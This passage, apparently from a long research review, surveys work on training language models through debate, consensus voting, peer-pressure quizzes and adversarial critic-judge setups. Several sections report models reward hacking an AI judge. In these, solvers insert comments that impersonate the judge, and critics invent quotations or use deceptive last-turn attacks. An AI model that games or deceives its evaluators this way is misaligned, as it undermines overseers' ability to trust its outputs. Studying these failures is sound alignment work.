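Samanta and colleagues trained four small models, with about 2 to 8 billion parameters, on 1,500 problems at a time. Preference optimization produced the largest gains in mathematics. On MATH, it raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score from 22.9 to 46.0 percent when the model answered alone and from 32.8 to 59.7 percent in debate. Training the model to imitate the majority responses left its solo score almost unchanged, at 23.2 percent.

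Labels from the answer key worked about as well as labels from the consensus. In one comparison on the same model, answer-key labels gave 45.1 percent and consensus labels gave 46.4 percent. People without an answer key can therefore use consensus labels instead. Since many of the consensus labels were wrong, the result also suggests that the training taught something besides which answers are correct.

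Part of that was probably brevity. To save computation, Samanta and colleagues limited responses to 256 tokens, and the untrained models often ran out of room before giving an answer. A response without an answer can't join a majority that has one, so training favours models that finish in time. The effect is large for the smallest model, Qwen-2B:

| Test and token limit | Before training | After training | Gain |
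|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 256 tokens | 11.6% | 26.8% | +15.2 |
| MATH, 2,048 tokens | 38.9% | 45.2% | +6.3 |
| GSM8K, 256 tokens | 25.9% | 52.7% | +26.8 |
| GSM8K, 2,048 tokens | 48.9% | 71.3% | +22.4 |

On MATH, lifting the token limit helped the untrained model more than training did. On GSM8K, most of the gain from training remained after the limit was lifted, but a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on three sets of problems gained 10.8 points with a 256-token limit and lost 0.2 with a 512-token limit.

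Samanta and colleagues attribute at least 69 percent of the gains they analysed to better reasoning. They attribute none of Qwen-2B's improvement on MATH to finishing within the limit, but doubling the limit raised the untrained model's score from 10.4 to 32.8 percent. Their breakdown therefore seems to understate the effect of the limit.

The claims about generalisation need similar care. Qwen-2B gained 16.3 points on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science that it had not trained on. Its score rose from 0.5 percent to about 17 percent, still below the 25 percent expected from random guessing among the four options. Much of the gain must come from simply giving a readable answer.

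With preference optimization, training on the debate's consensus led to larger gains when the model answered alone than training on a vote over the first answers, in all eight comparisons. For the 8B Llama on MATH, the gain was 17.1 points with the debate's consensus and 3.7 with the vote. But the debate used six responses and the vote used only three, so a fair comparison would need a vote over six answers.

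TTRL was less stable than MACA in these experiments. It gave Qwen-2B the largest gain on GSM8K, 24.5 points, but lowered the 3B Llama's score by 22.3 points. MACA didn't collapse over three cycles of debate and training, although most of its improvement came in the first. The 8B Llama's debate score on GSM8K was 74.0 percent before training, then 82.8, 82.6 and 85.6 percent after the three cycles. However, agreement among a model's answers isn't a useful training signal if the model can rarely solve the problem. Qwen-2B got no AMC problems right within 256 tokens, before or after training.

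### Training one model to replace the debate

Debate is expensive to run on every question, so another use of the consensus is to train one model that no longer needs it. Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE*, have several agents debate until they agree, or vote after five rounds if they don't. GRPO then trains a single model with the reward

r = 2 × (matches the consensus) + 0.5 × (correct format) + 0.5 × e^(−length/120)

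A correctly formatted response of 120 tokens receives a reward of 2.68 if it matches the consensus and 0.68 if it doesn't. The trained model replaces its earlier version in the next debate, and the cycle can repeat.

After one cycle, the six models Srivastava and colleagues trained improved by an average of 8.9 points on GSM-Plus, a harder variant of GSM8K. Answering alone, they also beat the three-agent debates by an average of 2.4 points. The smallest, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, rose from 42.0 to 55.9 percent, while its debate scored 53.3. But Qwen-2.5-7B fell from 90.7 to 88.3 percent on GSM8K, which the researchers attribute to debates that relied too much on shortcuts.

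The main results compare the trained model only with its original version and with the debate. They don't include models trained on a simple majority vote or on the answer key, so we can't tell how much the discussion contributed.

Transfer to other subjects depended on model size. After training on GSM8K, five of the six models improved on CommonsenseQA, but the 1.5B model lost 2.2 points. Models with fewer than 3 billion parameters also lost accuracy in a second cycle, when they had drifted far from their original behaviour. Sampling less randomly, at a temperature of 0.3 instead of 0.7, reduced the drift by a third and recovered up to 76 percent of the lost accuracy.

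### Learning from a different model's vote

A model trained on its own majority answers has no outside check on its biases. In *Co-RL*, Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026) train two models side by side and reward each for matching the other's majority answer. Neither model receives the other's responses as input, so they do not debate. The models share no weights, and both keep learning throughout training.

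Yang and colleagues analyse one question at a time and treat all wrong answers as one. A model that learns from its own vote then becomes more certain of whatever it already favours. If it is right more than half the time, it ends up always right, and if less than half, always wrong. When two models learn from each other at the same rate, the outcome depends on

p_A + p_B

where p_A and p_B are their chances of answering correctly at the start. Both models end up right if the sum is above 1 and wrong if it is below 1.

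Suppose A answers the concert question correctly with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.2. A's vote pulls B towards the correct answer, 40, while B's vote pulls A away from it. Because the two probabilities sum to 1.1, which is more than 1, B's rises above one half before A's can fall below it. From then on, each vote raises the other's probability of answering correctly.

Yang and colleagues imagine two models with these strengths on half of the questions and the reverse on the other half. Each would master only half of the questions by learning from its own votes, but both would master all of them by learning from each other. This helps only when the model that is right is more confident in its answer than the other is in its mistake. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, the sum is 0.9, so both models would end up wrong on every question, although each could have mastered half of them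 alone.

In the experiments, partners did help. Yang and colleagues paired Qwen models with Llama models of similar size and trained them on MATH problems without the answers. One model in each pair saw reworded questions, to make their mistakes less alike. These are averages over seven tests of mathematics, programming and science:

| Model | Untrained | Own vote (TTRL) | Answer key | Partner's vote |
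|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1% | 47.3% | 47.4% | 49.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 38.7% | 43.1% | 43.0% | 43.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4% | 54.9% | 57.9% | 58.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7% | 46.1% | 47.1% | 47.7% |

Co-RL, which uses a partner's vote, gave slightly higher average scores than even the answer key, but not always because of better mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B scored higher on all three mathematics tests with the answer key. Its average was higher with Co-RL because of GPQA, where it scored 31.3 percent, compared with 24.2 percent with the answer key. Llama-3.1-8B also improved on GPQA but became slightly worse at two of the three programming tests.

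TTRL and Co-RL differ more in stability. Late in training, TTRL's majority answers became less accurate and its 7B and 8B models collapsed, finishing about 22 points behind Co-RL on MATH500. The scores behind the table show gaps of only 2.0 and 4.6 points on that test, so those scores presumably predate the collapse.

Diversity seems to keep the partners useful. By the end of training, two copies of one model gave the same majority answer on 79.8 percent of problems. Models from different families agreed on 68.4 percent, or 60.4 percent when one of them saw reworded questions. Across twelve runs, lower agreement correlated with larger gains over TTRL (r = 0.88), though this doesn't show that disagreement caused the gains. Disagreement alone can't be the goal, since a partner that answered at random would disagree most.

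A model can benefit from a partner weaker than itself. Qwen2.5-7B reached 57.4 percent when it trained with the 3B version, compared with 54.9 percent from its own vote. When the 3B model served only as a teacher, the 7B model reached 55.8 percent.

Training two models takes twice as much compute as training one, so Yang and colleagues also trained both members of each pair with TTRL and gave both methods eight answers per test question. This comparison is fairer than the ones for SDRL and MACA. A combined vote, with four answers from each model, was 2.0 to 3.1 points more accurate after Co-RL than after TTRL.

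Co-RL also did better than CoMAS and MAPoRL, two methods in which agents discuss their answers during training. Starting from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Co-RL averaged 63.0 percent on a different set of seven tests, compared with 58.9 for CoMAS, which uses a language model to judge the discussion, and 58.2 for MAPoRL. Co-RL's partner came from another model family, which may matter more than the absence of discussion.

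## Does rewarding the form of a debate help, and do trained agents resist wrong peers?

Self-debate training rewards the final answer, regardless of the argument's form. Song, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, tried rewarding the form as well. They trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to argue with themselves in several labelled voices, then put them in a quiz with other players who were often wrong. The debating reward didn't help. Models that reasoned freely and were rewarded only for correct answers scored 65.6 percent alone and 60.7 percent among peers, about four points higher in each case than models trained with the debating prompt and reward.

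### A quiz with scripted peers

The test, called KAIROS, has 3,000 multiple-choice questions on reasoning, knowledge, common sense and creative problem-solving. The model first answers each question alone. It then gets the question again, along with the answers of three to six peers and a record of four earlier questions. The record shows how often the peers agreed with the model, from never to always.

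The peers are not real models. Song and colleagues write their answers to fit what the model said when it was alone:

| Peer's behaviour | If the model was right | If the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Gives the same right answer | Gives the same wrong answer |
| Oppose, hard | Gives the most plausible wrong answer | Gives another plausible wrong answer |
| Oppose, easy | Gives the least plausible wrong answer | Gives the right answer |

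Each behaviour is equally likely, so a peer is right only about a third of the time, whether or not the model was right. The record doesn't help the model tell which peers are right, because it measures agreement with the model instead of accuracy, and the peers' current behaviour doesn't depend on it. A model could therefore ignore its peers in this quiz without lowering its score. In an ordinary debate, the peers are usually about as accurate as the model itself, so a model whose KAIROS score drops wouldn't necessarily do badly in an ordinary debate.

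The quiz is also a mild test because the peers name an option without arguing for it. Ko et al. (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities*, found that an agent's accuracy fell further when hostile peers made longer arguments, and when there were more of them or they were more capable.

### Why a model can correct more than it spoils and still lose

Song and colleagues measure two things. Utility, U, is the share of initially wrong answers that the model corrects among peers. Resistance, R, is the share of initially right answers that it keeps. If p is the model's accuracy alone, then

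accuracy among peers = pR + (1 − p)U

Suppose a model starts with 60 percent of its answers right, keeps 75 percent of those (a resistance of 0.75) and corrects 30 percent of the rest (a utility of 0.30). It gains 0.4 × 0.30 = 12 points and loses 0.6 × 0.25 = 15, so its accuracy falls from 60 to 57 percent. It corrects a larger share of its wrong answers than it loses of its right ones, but accuracy still falls because it started with more right answers than wrong ones. To break even, it would need a resistance of 0.80 or a utility of 0.375, with the other rate unchanged.

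With the same R and U, a weaker model that starts at 50 percent accuracy would gain 15 points and lose 12.5, for a net gain of 2.5. The break-even point is a starting accuracy of about 55 percent. Any training that makes a model more accurate on its own will therefore tend to make its peers look more harmful, even if the model responds to them exactly as before.

This matters for a third measure, which Song and colleagues call robustness:

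robustness = (accuracy among peers − accuracy alone) / accuracy alone

For the model that falls from 60 to 57 percent, it is −3/60, or −5 percent.

### What the inner voice reward pays for

The debating prompt tells the model to hold an internal debate between voices, each labelled with an adjective, before it answers. The reward for the response is

R = λ₁ × correctness + λ₂ × format + λ₃ × inner voice

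(R here is the reward, not resistance.) Correctness requires an exact match with the right answer. The format term checks that the reasoning and the answer are between the proper tags. The inner voice term has three parts:

- a pattern search looks for labels such as "Curious voice";
- a clustering program estimates how many distinct voices there are, from numerical representations of the text of each turn;
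- a bonus goes to responses in which an earlier voice comes back after another has spoken.

Song and colleagues say they tuned the three weights but don't give their values. They also describe the second part in two ways. In the main text, the program compares the adjectives to make sure they differ in meaning, while in the appendix it compares what the voices say.

Neither version checks whether the voices disagree. The correct answer to the concert question is 40, but a "Curious voice" could propose taking 20 percent off 48, a "Cautious voice" could remark that percentages are easy to get wrong, and the curious voice could then calculate 38.4. This exchange could earn the whole inner voice reward because it has two labels, two voices that sound different and a return to the first voice, even though neither voice questions the method.

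The sample output in the project's code repository, declare-lab's *KAIROS*, also contains little debate. A curious voice considers what the question is about, a sceptical voice adds another consideration, and an analytical voice picks an answer. The sceptical voice says "Wait" but doesn't reject anything the curious voice said.

A small reward for form can still have a large effect on training. Suppose all eight responses to a question are wrong, but two of them earn an extra 0.1 for bringing back an earlier voice. With only an outcome reward, the model would learn nothing from this group. With the bonus, GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which gives those two responses as large an advantage as if they had been the only right answers in the group. Form therefore has the most influence on questions the model can't solve.

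*Learning to Adjudicate* (2026), which trains a system to judge whether products match a shopper's search, uses a more careful reward for form. Three expert agents give verdicts, and a verifier weighs them and decides. The verifier's reward is

0.1 × format + 0.8 × result + 0.1 × reasoning

with the last two terms counting only if the format is valid. Half of the reasoning score depends on whether the verifier completes the required steps, covers all three experts' verdicts and writes a conclusion. The other half depends on whether the conclusion matches its final answer. A verdict that earns nothing for its result can still collect 0.2, but at least part of that is for consistency, which a model can't get just by adding labels. The experts have a separate reward that compares their answers before and after debate with the correct one.

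### Free reasoning against staged debate

Song and colleagues trained with GRPO on 10,000 questions from other sources than the test. Some runs included peers' answers and past records in the training prompts, and others did not. The scores they give for each dataset yield these averages over five models:

| Training | Alone | Among peers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 51.2% | −3.8 |
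| Supervised fine-tuning, with peers | 53.3% | 44.3% | −9.0 |
| GRPO with peers, free reasoning, outcome reward | 65.6% | 60.7% | −4.9 |
| GRPO with peers, debating prompt and reward | 61.7% | 57.0% | −4.7 |
| GRPO without peers, free reasoning, outcome reward | 67.0% | 56.7% | −10.3 |
| GRPO without peers, debating prompt and reward | 61.9% | 53.4% | −8.5 |

Among peers, staged debate lowered scores by 5.6 points on reasoning questions, 4.9 on creative ones, and 1.6 on both knowledge and common sense. One of the exceptions was the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which scored 68.2 percent on common sense after debate training and 62.6 percent after free reasoning.

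These runs change the prompt and the reward together, so we can't tell which did the damage. Song and colleagues also tried the debating prompt with a plain outcome reward, and report robustness about 1 percent better than in the untrained models. This hints that the prompt alone does little harm to robustness, but the figure is a single average. Their explanation is that models do better with a simpler objective.

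These results don't contradict Kim and colleagues' finding that inner dialogue can appear when training rewards only accuracy and format. In that setup, the model could drop conversational habits that didn't increase its reward, as it did with perspective shifts late in training. The inner voice reward requires the model to keep the voices whether or not they are useful.

Including peers in the training prompts affects the gap more than the form of the reasoning does. With free reasoning, including them lowered the score by 1.4 points when the model worked alone and raised it by 4.0 points in the quiz. Every trained model would have scored higher in the quiz if it had kept its first answer. The best result in the table would be 67.0 percent, from a model trained without peers that ignored them in the quiz. Ignoring peers would be a poor strategy if they were better, so KAIROS can't determine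 how much a model should listen to them.

Part of each drop may come from losing the benefit of a majority vote rather than from the peers. According to the paper's overview of the test, the initial answer is the majority of several generations, but the answer given among peers may be a single generation. Asking the question again without peers, as Batra and colleagues did in their reflection control, would separate the two effects.

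### What training did to resistance and utility

Supervised fine-tuning made the models more likely to give in to wrong peers. On average, it lowered resistance by 16.3 points and raised utility by only 6.6. With those changes, the model with 60 percent accuracy would have a resistance of 0.587 and a utility of 0.366. Its accuracy among peers would then be 0.6 × 0.587 + 0.4 × 0.366 ≈ 0.50, a loss of ten points instead of three.

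In some of the detailed results, the models seem to be copying their peers. After fine-tuning, the 7B Qwen model kept 100 percent of its right answers when peers supported them, up from 81. The 3B Llama model corrected 94.5 percent of its wrong answers when peers gave the right one, up from 44.1. A model that always repeated its peers would score 100 percent in both situations, but it would also drop every right answer that its peers unanimously opposed. The training examples were templated correct answers, so the models had no reasoning to imitate.

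GRPO did better, leaving resistance within a point of its original level and keeping an improvement in utility. But the models were still easy to mislead. The untrained 14B Qwen model kept 54.0 percent of its right answers when peers that had previously always agreed with it gave the most plausible wrong answer, compared with 67.5 percent when the peers had never agreed with it. GRPO raised the 54.0 figure only to 57.7 percent.

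The choice of training questions can undo even that. In one set of runs, Song and colleagues kept only questions that the model had initially got wrong, in order to concentrate on difficult cases. The model's first answer to each of these questions is wrong, so sticking to it never earns a reward. The 14B Qwen model, trained this way with free reasoning, scored 73.0 percent alone and 52.2 percent among peers, compared with 76.4 and 71.5 percent when trained on the full set of questions. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues saw a milder version of the same problem when they trained a model only to accept persuasion.

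### Did reinforcement learning make the models more robust?

Song and colleagues give three different accounts of how GRPO training affects robustness in their 2025 paper. In the abstract, they write that the best GRPO set-up was less robust than the untrained models. In the results section, they describe its robustness as comparable, and in the appendix it is slightly better, averaging −7.26 percent against −7.70 percent without training.

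The appendix figure is wrong because the summary table's row for the untrained 8B Llama model contains scores from a different condition, in which a prompt encouraged the model to be confident and think for itself. The correct scores are in the detailed tables. On reasoning questions, for example, the model's robustness is −4.5 percent, not −27.7 percent. With the correct row, the average for the untrained models is about −6.6 percent, and GRPO is slightly worse instead of slightly better. This agrees with the abstract, but a difference of 0.7 points across five models is too small to conclude much from.

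The final version of the paper, Song, Pala and colleagues' *Measuring and Mitigating Rapport Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), has a more favourable conclusion. According to its abstract, larger models resist social influence better, and carefully configured GRPO improves both robustness and performance in smaller ones. The 2025 scores support the claim about GRPO when the comparison is with GRPO that leaves peers out of the training prompts, where the drop was twice as large, but not when it is with no training.

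Robustness also should not be a goal in itself, because it depends on a model's starting accuracy as well as how the model treats its peers. With R = 0.75 and U = 0.30, a model loses a quarter of a point among peers if it starts at 55 percent, but about six points if it starts at 65.6 percent. The best GRPO set-up raised accuracy among peers by 9.5 points, and most people choosing a model for a team would prefer that to a smaller gap. Resistance and utility better show whether the model has learned anything about other agents, and by those measures it learned a little.

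### Rewarding agents for staying calm

Tang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Variance*, train directly against what they call debate collapse, where a group settles on faulty reasoning. They had five different open models debate for five rounds and measured how often agents changed their answers, how much they disagreed and how uncertain the final vote was. All three were higher in debates that failed. On GSM8K, vote uncertainty, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.67 in failed debates and 0.09 in successful ones.

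Their method, Uncertainty-Driven Policy Optimization, turns the three measures into rewards:

reward = α × stability + β × agreement + γ × settled outcome + λ × correct outcome

Stability is highest when no agent changes its answer, and agreement is highest when all agents agree from the first round on. Each agent has its own weights, and agents that were more uncertain in the past get stronger rewards for stability.

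Only the last term depends on whether the answer is correct. Suppose three agents give the wrong answer to the concert question, 38.4, and repeat it for two rounds of debate. They get 1 for each of the first three terms and 0 for correctness. In another debate, one agent starts with the correct answer, 40, and the other two switch from 38.4 to 40 after the first exchange. By the published formulas, this debate gets 0.33 for stability, 0.78 for agreement, 1 for its settled outcome and 1 for correctness. If every weight is 1, the first debate totals 3.0 and the second 3.1. If the first three weights double, the first debate scores higher, 6.0 to 5.2.

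To address this problem, Tang and colleagues include the reward for correctness so that training reinforces stability only when the answer is right. The example suggests that this depends heavily on how the rewards are weighted. Uncertainty also may not be what causes the failures. Hard questions produce both disagreement and wrong answers, and learning to stop disagreeing about them does not by itself solve them. Batra and colleagues found that debate already makes agents settle on the same wrong answer more often.

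Tang and colleagues report that their method recovered from collapse with more than 25 percent higher accuracy than earlier ways of training agents together, and also helped when one agent deliberately introduced errors. The reward also included correctness, so we can't tell from these results how much the stability rewards contributed.

The uncertainty measures may be more useful for deciding when to distrust a debate. In tests with a saboteur, Tang and colleagues ranked debates by uncertainty and kept the least uncertain half, which reached accuracies of up to 100 percent. Rewarding low uncertainty could make the measures less useful for this purpose, because a trained group might be just as certain when it is wrong.

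### Rewarding verdicts for their evidence

*PROVE* avoids rewarding either agreement or independence. Its remedy for blind acceptance of a peer's work is to make the reward depend on whether the agent has received the peer's complete work log:

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Log received, peer's work correct | +1 | −1 |
| Log received, peer's work wrong | −1 | +1 |
| No log received | −1 | 0 |

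Without the log, rejecting is better however reliable the peer is. With the log, a correct verdict earns more than refusing to judge, so rejecting everything is not the best strategy. Training Qwen3.6-27B with this reward cut from 65.0 to 1.0 percent the share of episodes in which both agents accepted each other's work without the log. It did not detectably change how well the agents did their own tasks.

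The principle is harder to apply to the concert question because the evidence is an argument rather than a file. A trainer could reward an agent for switching only after it has written out a check, such as adding 20 percent to 38.4. But a program that only looked for the presence of a check would have the same weakness as the one that looks for voices. In PROVE, a program compares the messages an agent received with the peer's actual log, and the agent can't produce a missing log by changing its wording. For a debate about mathematics, the closest equivalent would be a program that verifies the disputed step itself.

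## What happens when debaters are rewarded for convincing a judge?

A program can check the answer to a competition problem, but not whether code will be easy to maintain or whether a research plan is sound. When a program can't check the work, the reward has to come from a judge, either a person or, in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another language model. In the blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect developers to use current models to judge the next generation, partly because people can't quickly read attempts that run to millions of tokens. They also warn that convincing a judge is often easier than doing the task. Adversarial debate adds a second model that earns its reward by exposing mistakes.

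### Why a lie might be hard to sustain

Suppose a solver claims that there are 26 prime numbers up to 100, when there are 25. The judge can't count them all but can test a single number. The solver must say how many of its 26 primes lie in each half of the range. The true counts are 15 and 10, so at least one of its counts is false, and the opponent points to that half. The solver must then split that half too. After at most seven splits, it is defending a claim about one number, perhaps that 91 is prime, and the judge can check that 91 = 7 × 13. This attack fails against an honest solver, because all its smaller counts are true.

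Irving and colleagues use a general version of this example to show how a judge that can make only small checks could settle a much larger question. Most real arguments don't divide so cleanly into small checks, and the judge may get the last step wrong. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) proves that a few wrong verdicts can cause a large error in what a model learns. It also shows that adversarial debate is not always the best way to learn from a judge.

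### Dividing the judge's votes

In the simplest version of debate training, a solver answers a question, a critic attacks the answer, and the judge votes several times on whether the answer is right. If r is the fraction of votes for the solver, then

solver's reward = r

critic's reward = 1 − r

If six of eight votes go to the solver, the solver gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The two rewards always add up to 1, so each agent gains what the other loses. Averaging eight votes also gives a less noisy reward than a single verdict.

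Suppose the solver answers 38.4 to the concert question (the correct answer is 40). It would get six of eight votes if the critic said nothing useful. The critic points out that 38.4 plus 20 percent is 46.08, not 48, which leaves the solver with one vote and raises the critic's reward from 0.25 to 0.875. Now suppose the solver answers 40 and would get all eight votes. A critic that concedes gets no reward, while one that turns two votes with a misleading objection gets 0.25. The formula rewards true and false objections alike, so the training can work only if true objections sway the judge more than false ones.

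### An early gain on reading comprehension

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael reported the first gain in judge accuracy from training debaters. Two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model read a short story, and one defended the right answer to a multiple-choice question while the other defended a wrong answer. Each wrote an opening speech without seeing the other's, then a second speech in reply. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts, and it could see only the passages of the story that the debaters quoted.

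A speech earned the judge's final confidence in the speaker's side. The trainer sampled two speeches at each turn, continued the debate from both, and applied preference optimization. The usual method records only which speech did better, but Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference:

target preference for speech 1 = σ(7 × (r₁ − r₂))

If the judge's confidence is 0.80 after one speech and 0.60 after the other, the target is σ(1.4) ≈ 0.80. If the confidences are 0.80 and 0.78, the target is only 0.53, so the model learns little from a difference that may be noise.

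Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points on 433 questions, although the reward did not depend on which answer was right. For comparison, Arnesen and colleagues trained a persuader to argue for an assigned answer without an opponent. Training increased how often it convinced the judge from 36 to 50 percent of cases, but did not make the judge more accurate.

The two kinds of training also produced different speeches. Trained debaters quoted nearly twice as many words from the story as they had before training. The lone persuader seemed to quote less, and 98 percent of the quoted material in its second speech repeated its first. The debaters' win rates under an untrained GPT-4o judge had a correlation of 0.98 with their win rates under the original judge. For the persuader, the correlation was 0.51, so it had probably learned some tricks that worked mainly on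 the judge it trained with.

Refutation seems to have contributed little. Averaged over training, the judge was right 77 percent of the time with debate, 75 percent with two persuaders who argued opposite sides without seeing each other's speeches, and 68 percent with one persuader. It also did as well with one-turn debates, in which neither side can reply. Seeing evidence for both answers accounts for most of the benefit, so the experiment only weakly supports the idea that lies are easy to refute. It also can't show whether debate improves a model's own answers, because the trainer assigned the answers.

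### Training a solver against a critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the paper behind the blog post, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) evaluated the solver's own answers. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on AIME-like mathematics problems. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model whose weights stayed fixed. Working alone, the judge solved about two thirds of the problems. The trained model started slightly below that level but soon passed it, so for most of the training a weaker model judged a stronger one.

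They compared four set-ups:

- A solver works alone, and the judge votes on whether its final answer is right.
- A critic responds to the solution before the judge votes.
- The solver also writes a rebuttal to the critic.
- A solver works alone, and a program compares its answer with the key.

Only the last of these takes its reward from the answer key, and it serves as a rough ceiling. In the other three, Kenton and colleagues used the answer key only to measure the results.

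The solver and critic are the same model with different prompts. The judge reads only the text they present, not their private reasoning. For each training problem, the trainer picks one turn at random, keeps the text before it fixed and samples several versions of that turn. Each version leads to its own verdict, so the trainer can compare a critique with other critiques of the same solution.

When deployed, the model gives only its first answer. Brown-Cohen and Kenton therefore accept that a critic may lie during training, as long as its attacks make the solver's first answer more reliable.

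| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Solver alone, judge's votes | 72.6% |
| Solver and critic, judge's votes | 74.7% |
| Solver alone, answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed (74.7 − 72.6)/(77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45 percent of the gap between the judge and the answer key. This percentage is less certain than the two-point gain because the answer-key score comes from a single run. If the true peak of that score were one point higher, debate would have closed only 37 percent of the gap. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9 percent probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at one problem as independent.

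### Why a stable judge matters more than two points

When the solver trained alone, its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then declined. With a critic, accuracy reached its peak more slowly but then stayed near it. Research plans and essays have no answer key, so a developer training on them can't tell when accuracy starts to fall. If they trained for too long, they would lose much less accuracy with a critic.

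Kenton and colleagues track the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FN are the numbers of right answers that the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN are the numbers of wrong answers that it accepts and rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

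Here is an invented case in which a solver gets 70 of 100 answers right, both early and late in training:

| Stage | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | Average reward | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 63 | 7 | 6 | 24 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Late | 68 | 2 | 24 | 6 | 0.92 | 0.29 |

The reward has risen by a third with no increase in correct answers. In the real training runs, the judge's MCC fell steadily when the solver trained alone but remained stable for much longer when the solver faced a critic.

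The transcripts show that the lone solver fooled the judge by adding comments that impersonated the judge or a nonexistent critic. Thirty percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions contained such comments, and by 60 percent of the way through, nearly all did. Meanwhile, the judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Solvers trained with a critic didn't learn to add these comments, though they still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

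These tricks transfer easily from one problem to another. When the answer key determined the reward, the model scored much better on its training problems than on new ones, but this gap was far smaller when the judge's votes determined the reward. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar on every question, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to particular problems. If so, even a few exploitable questions in a training set could do widespread damage.

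Two simpler remedies failed. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster reward hacking than the baseline. Making the solver write in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy, and its performance then dropped quickly.

### When the critic misleads the judge

The critic can also exploit the judge. In preliminary runs without a word limit, its critiques kept getting longer, and it soon won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy then collapsed. The critic has an advantage because it reads the solution before choosing its attack, while the solver has to prepare for any attack.

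Kenton and colleagues restored the balance by penalising critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words. Training was similar with all three limits. But a subtle mistake may take more than 150 words to explain, so a limit can prevent useful explanations as well as verbose bluffs. Kenton and colleagues think that, without some such restriction, debaters will probably learn to hack the judge by default.

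Even with the limit, the critic did not become honest. When prompted to confirm correct solutions and mention only important flaws, it often conceded early in training but rarely did later, and it ended up behaving like a critic prompted to make the strongest case against the solver. Some of its objections identified steps the solver had skipped, but others were quibbles, such as whether the numbers in a problem should be real or complex.

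Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent study by Wells et al. (2026), in which the solver's accuracy rose while the critic increasingly misled the judge. The critic learned to denounce correct solutions in harsh, emotive language. In a four-turn version, it first said the solution looked correct, then attacked it in the final turn, after the solver's last chance to reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

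A solver can keep improving even when unfair critiques mislead the judge. Suppose these critiques cut the average reward for correct solutions from 0.9 to 0.3, and for wrong ones from 0.4 to 0.1. The judge now rejects most solutions of both kinds, but correct ones still earn 0.2 more than wrong ones, so training still favours them. The solver's accuracy alone would not reveal that the judge is being misled.

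The two experiments differ in several ways:

| | Wells et al. | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct | Gemini 2.5 Flash-class |
| Problems | MATH, which the policy could already largely solve | Harder, AIME-like problems |
| Private reasoning | At most 768 tokens | No comparable limit |
| Visible critique | At most 768 tokens | At most 50 to 150 words |

Kenton and colleagues emphasise the difficulty of the problems. They think Wells et al. restricted the reasoning to weaken a policy that had too little left to learn. Easy problems could also encourage dishonest criticism. If a solver is right 95 percent of the time, a critic that objects only to real mistakes can win at most one exchange in twenty, so it must mislead the judge to win more. Short reasoning may add to this incentive by leaving the critic less room to find real mistakes.

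Critique length is at least as plausible an explanation. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and a different model, and their critic still dominated until they limited the length of its critiques. Critiques in the other study could be several times longer than theirs. Neither study varied problem difficulty, model and critique length separately, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

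### A weaker judge and a truthful critic

To simulate a less capable supervisor, Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its response to fewer than fifty words. The lone solver hacked this judge faster. A critic helped, and a critic followed by a rebuttal helped more, with accuracy nearly matching that of the normal judge with a critic alone. In preliminary tests, the rebuttal gave no advantage with the normal judge, which was already performing well.

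The improvement came despite the debaters' poor conduct. The critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, while the solver's rebuttals used bold type, capitals and accusations. The weakened judge focused more on the mathematics after reading both sides' arguments than after reading only the critic's.

Kenton and colleagues also prompted the solver to give wrong answers. Training overrode this instruction, with or without a critic, and peak accuracy with the normal judge was about the same as before. Apparently, the solver could win votes more easily by solving the problem than by defending a mistake. They note that this is a mild test, because a prompt is easier to overcome than misbehaviour that a model has learned.

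To separate finding mistakes from explaining them, Kenton and colleagues ran a further experiment in which they kept the solver fixed and trained only the critic, using the true labels. The critic learned reasonably well when it was rewarded for classifying solutions correctly itself, but slowly when it was rewarded for leading the judge to the correct verdict. It could evidently recognise many mistakes that it had trouble getting the judge to accept. The judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or the judge may have tended to keep its initial judgment. Either problem would limit what debate can achieve, even with a more capable critic.

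### Does the critic need training?

In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, a fixed critic did no better than having no critic at all, and they concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the solver. Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, found in 2026 that a fixed critic was enough. They imitated training by selecting from a large pool of responses, without changing any weights:

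1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes 50 solutions to a problem and 50 critiques of each solution.
2. A weaker model judges every pair.
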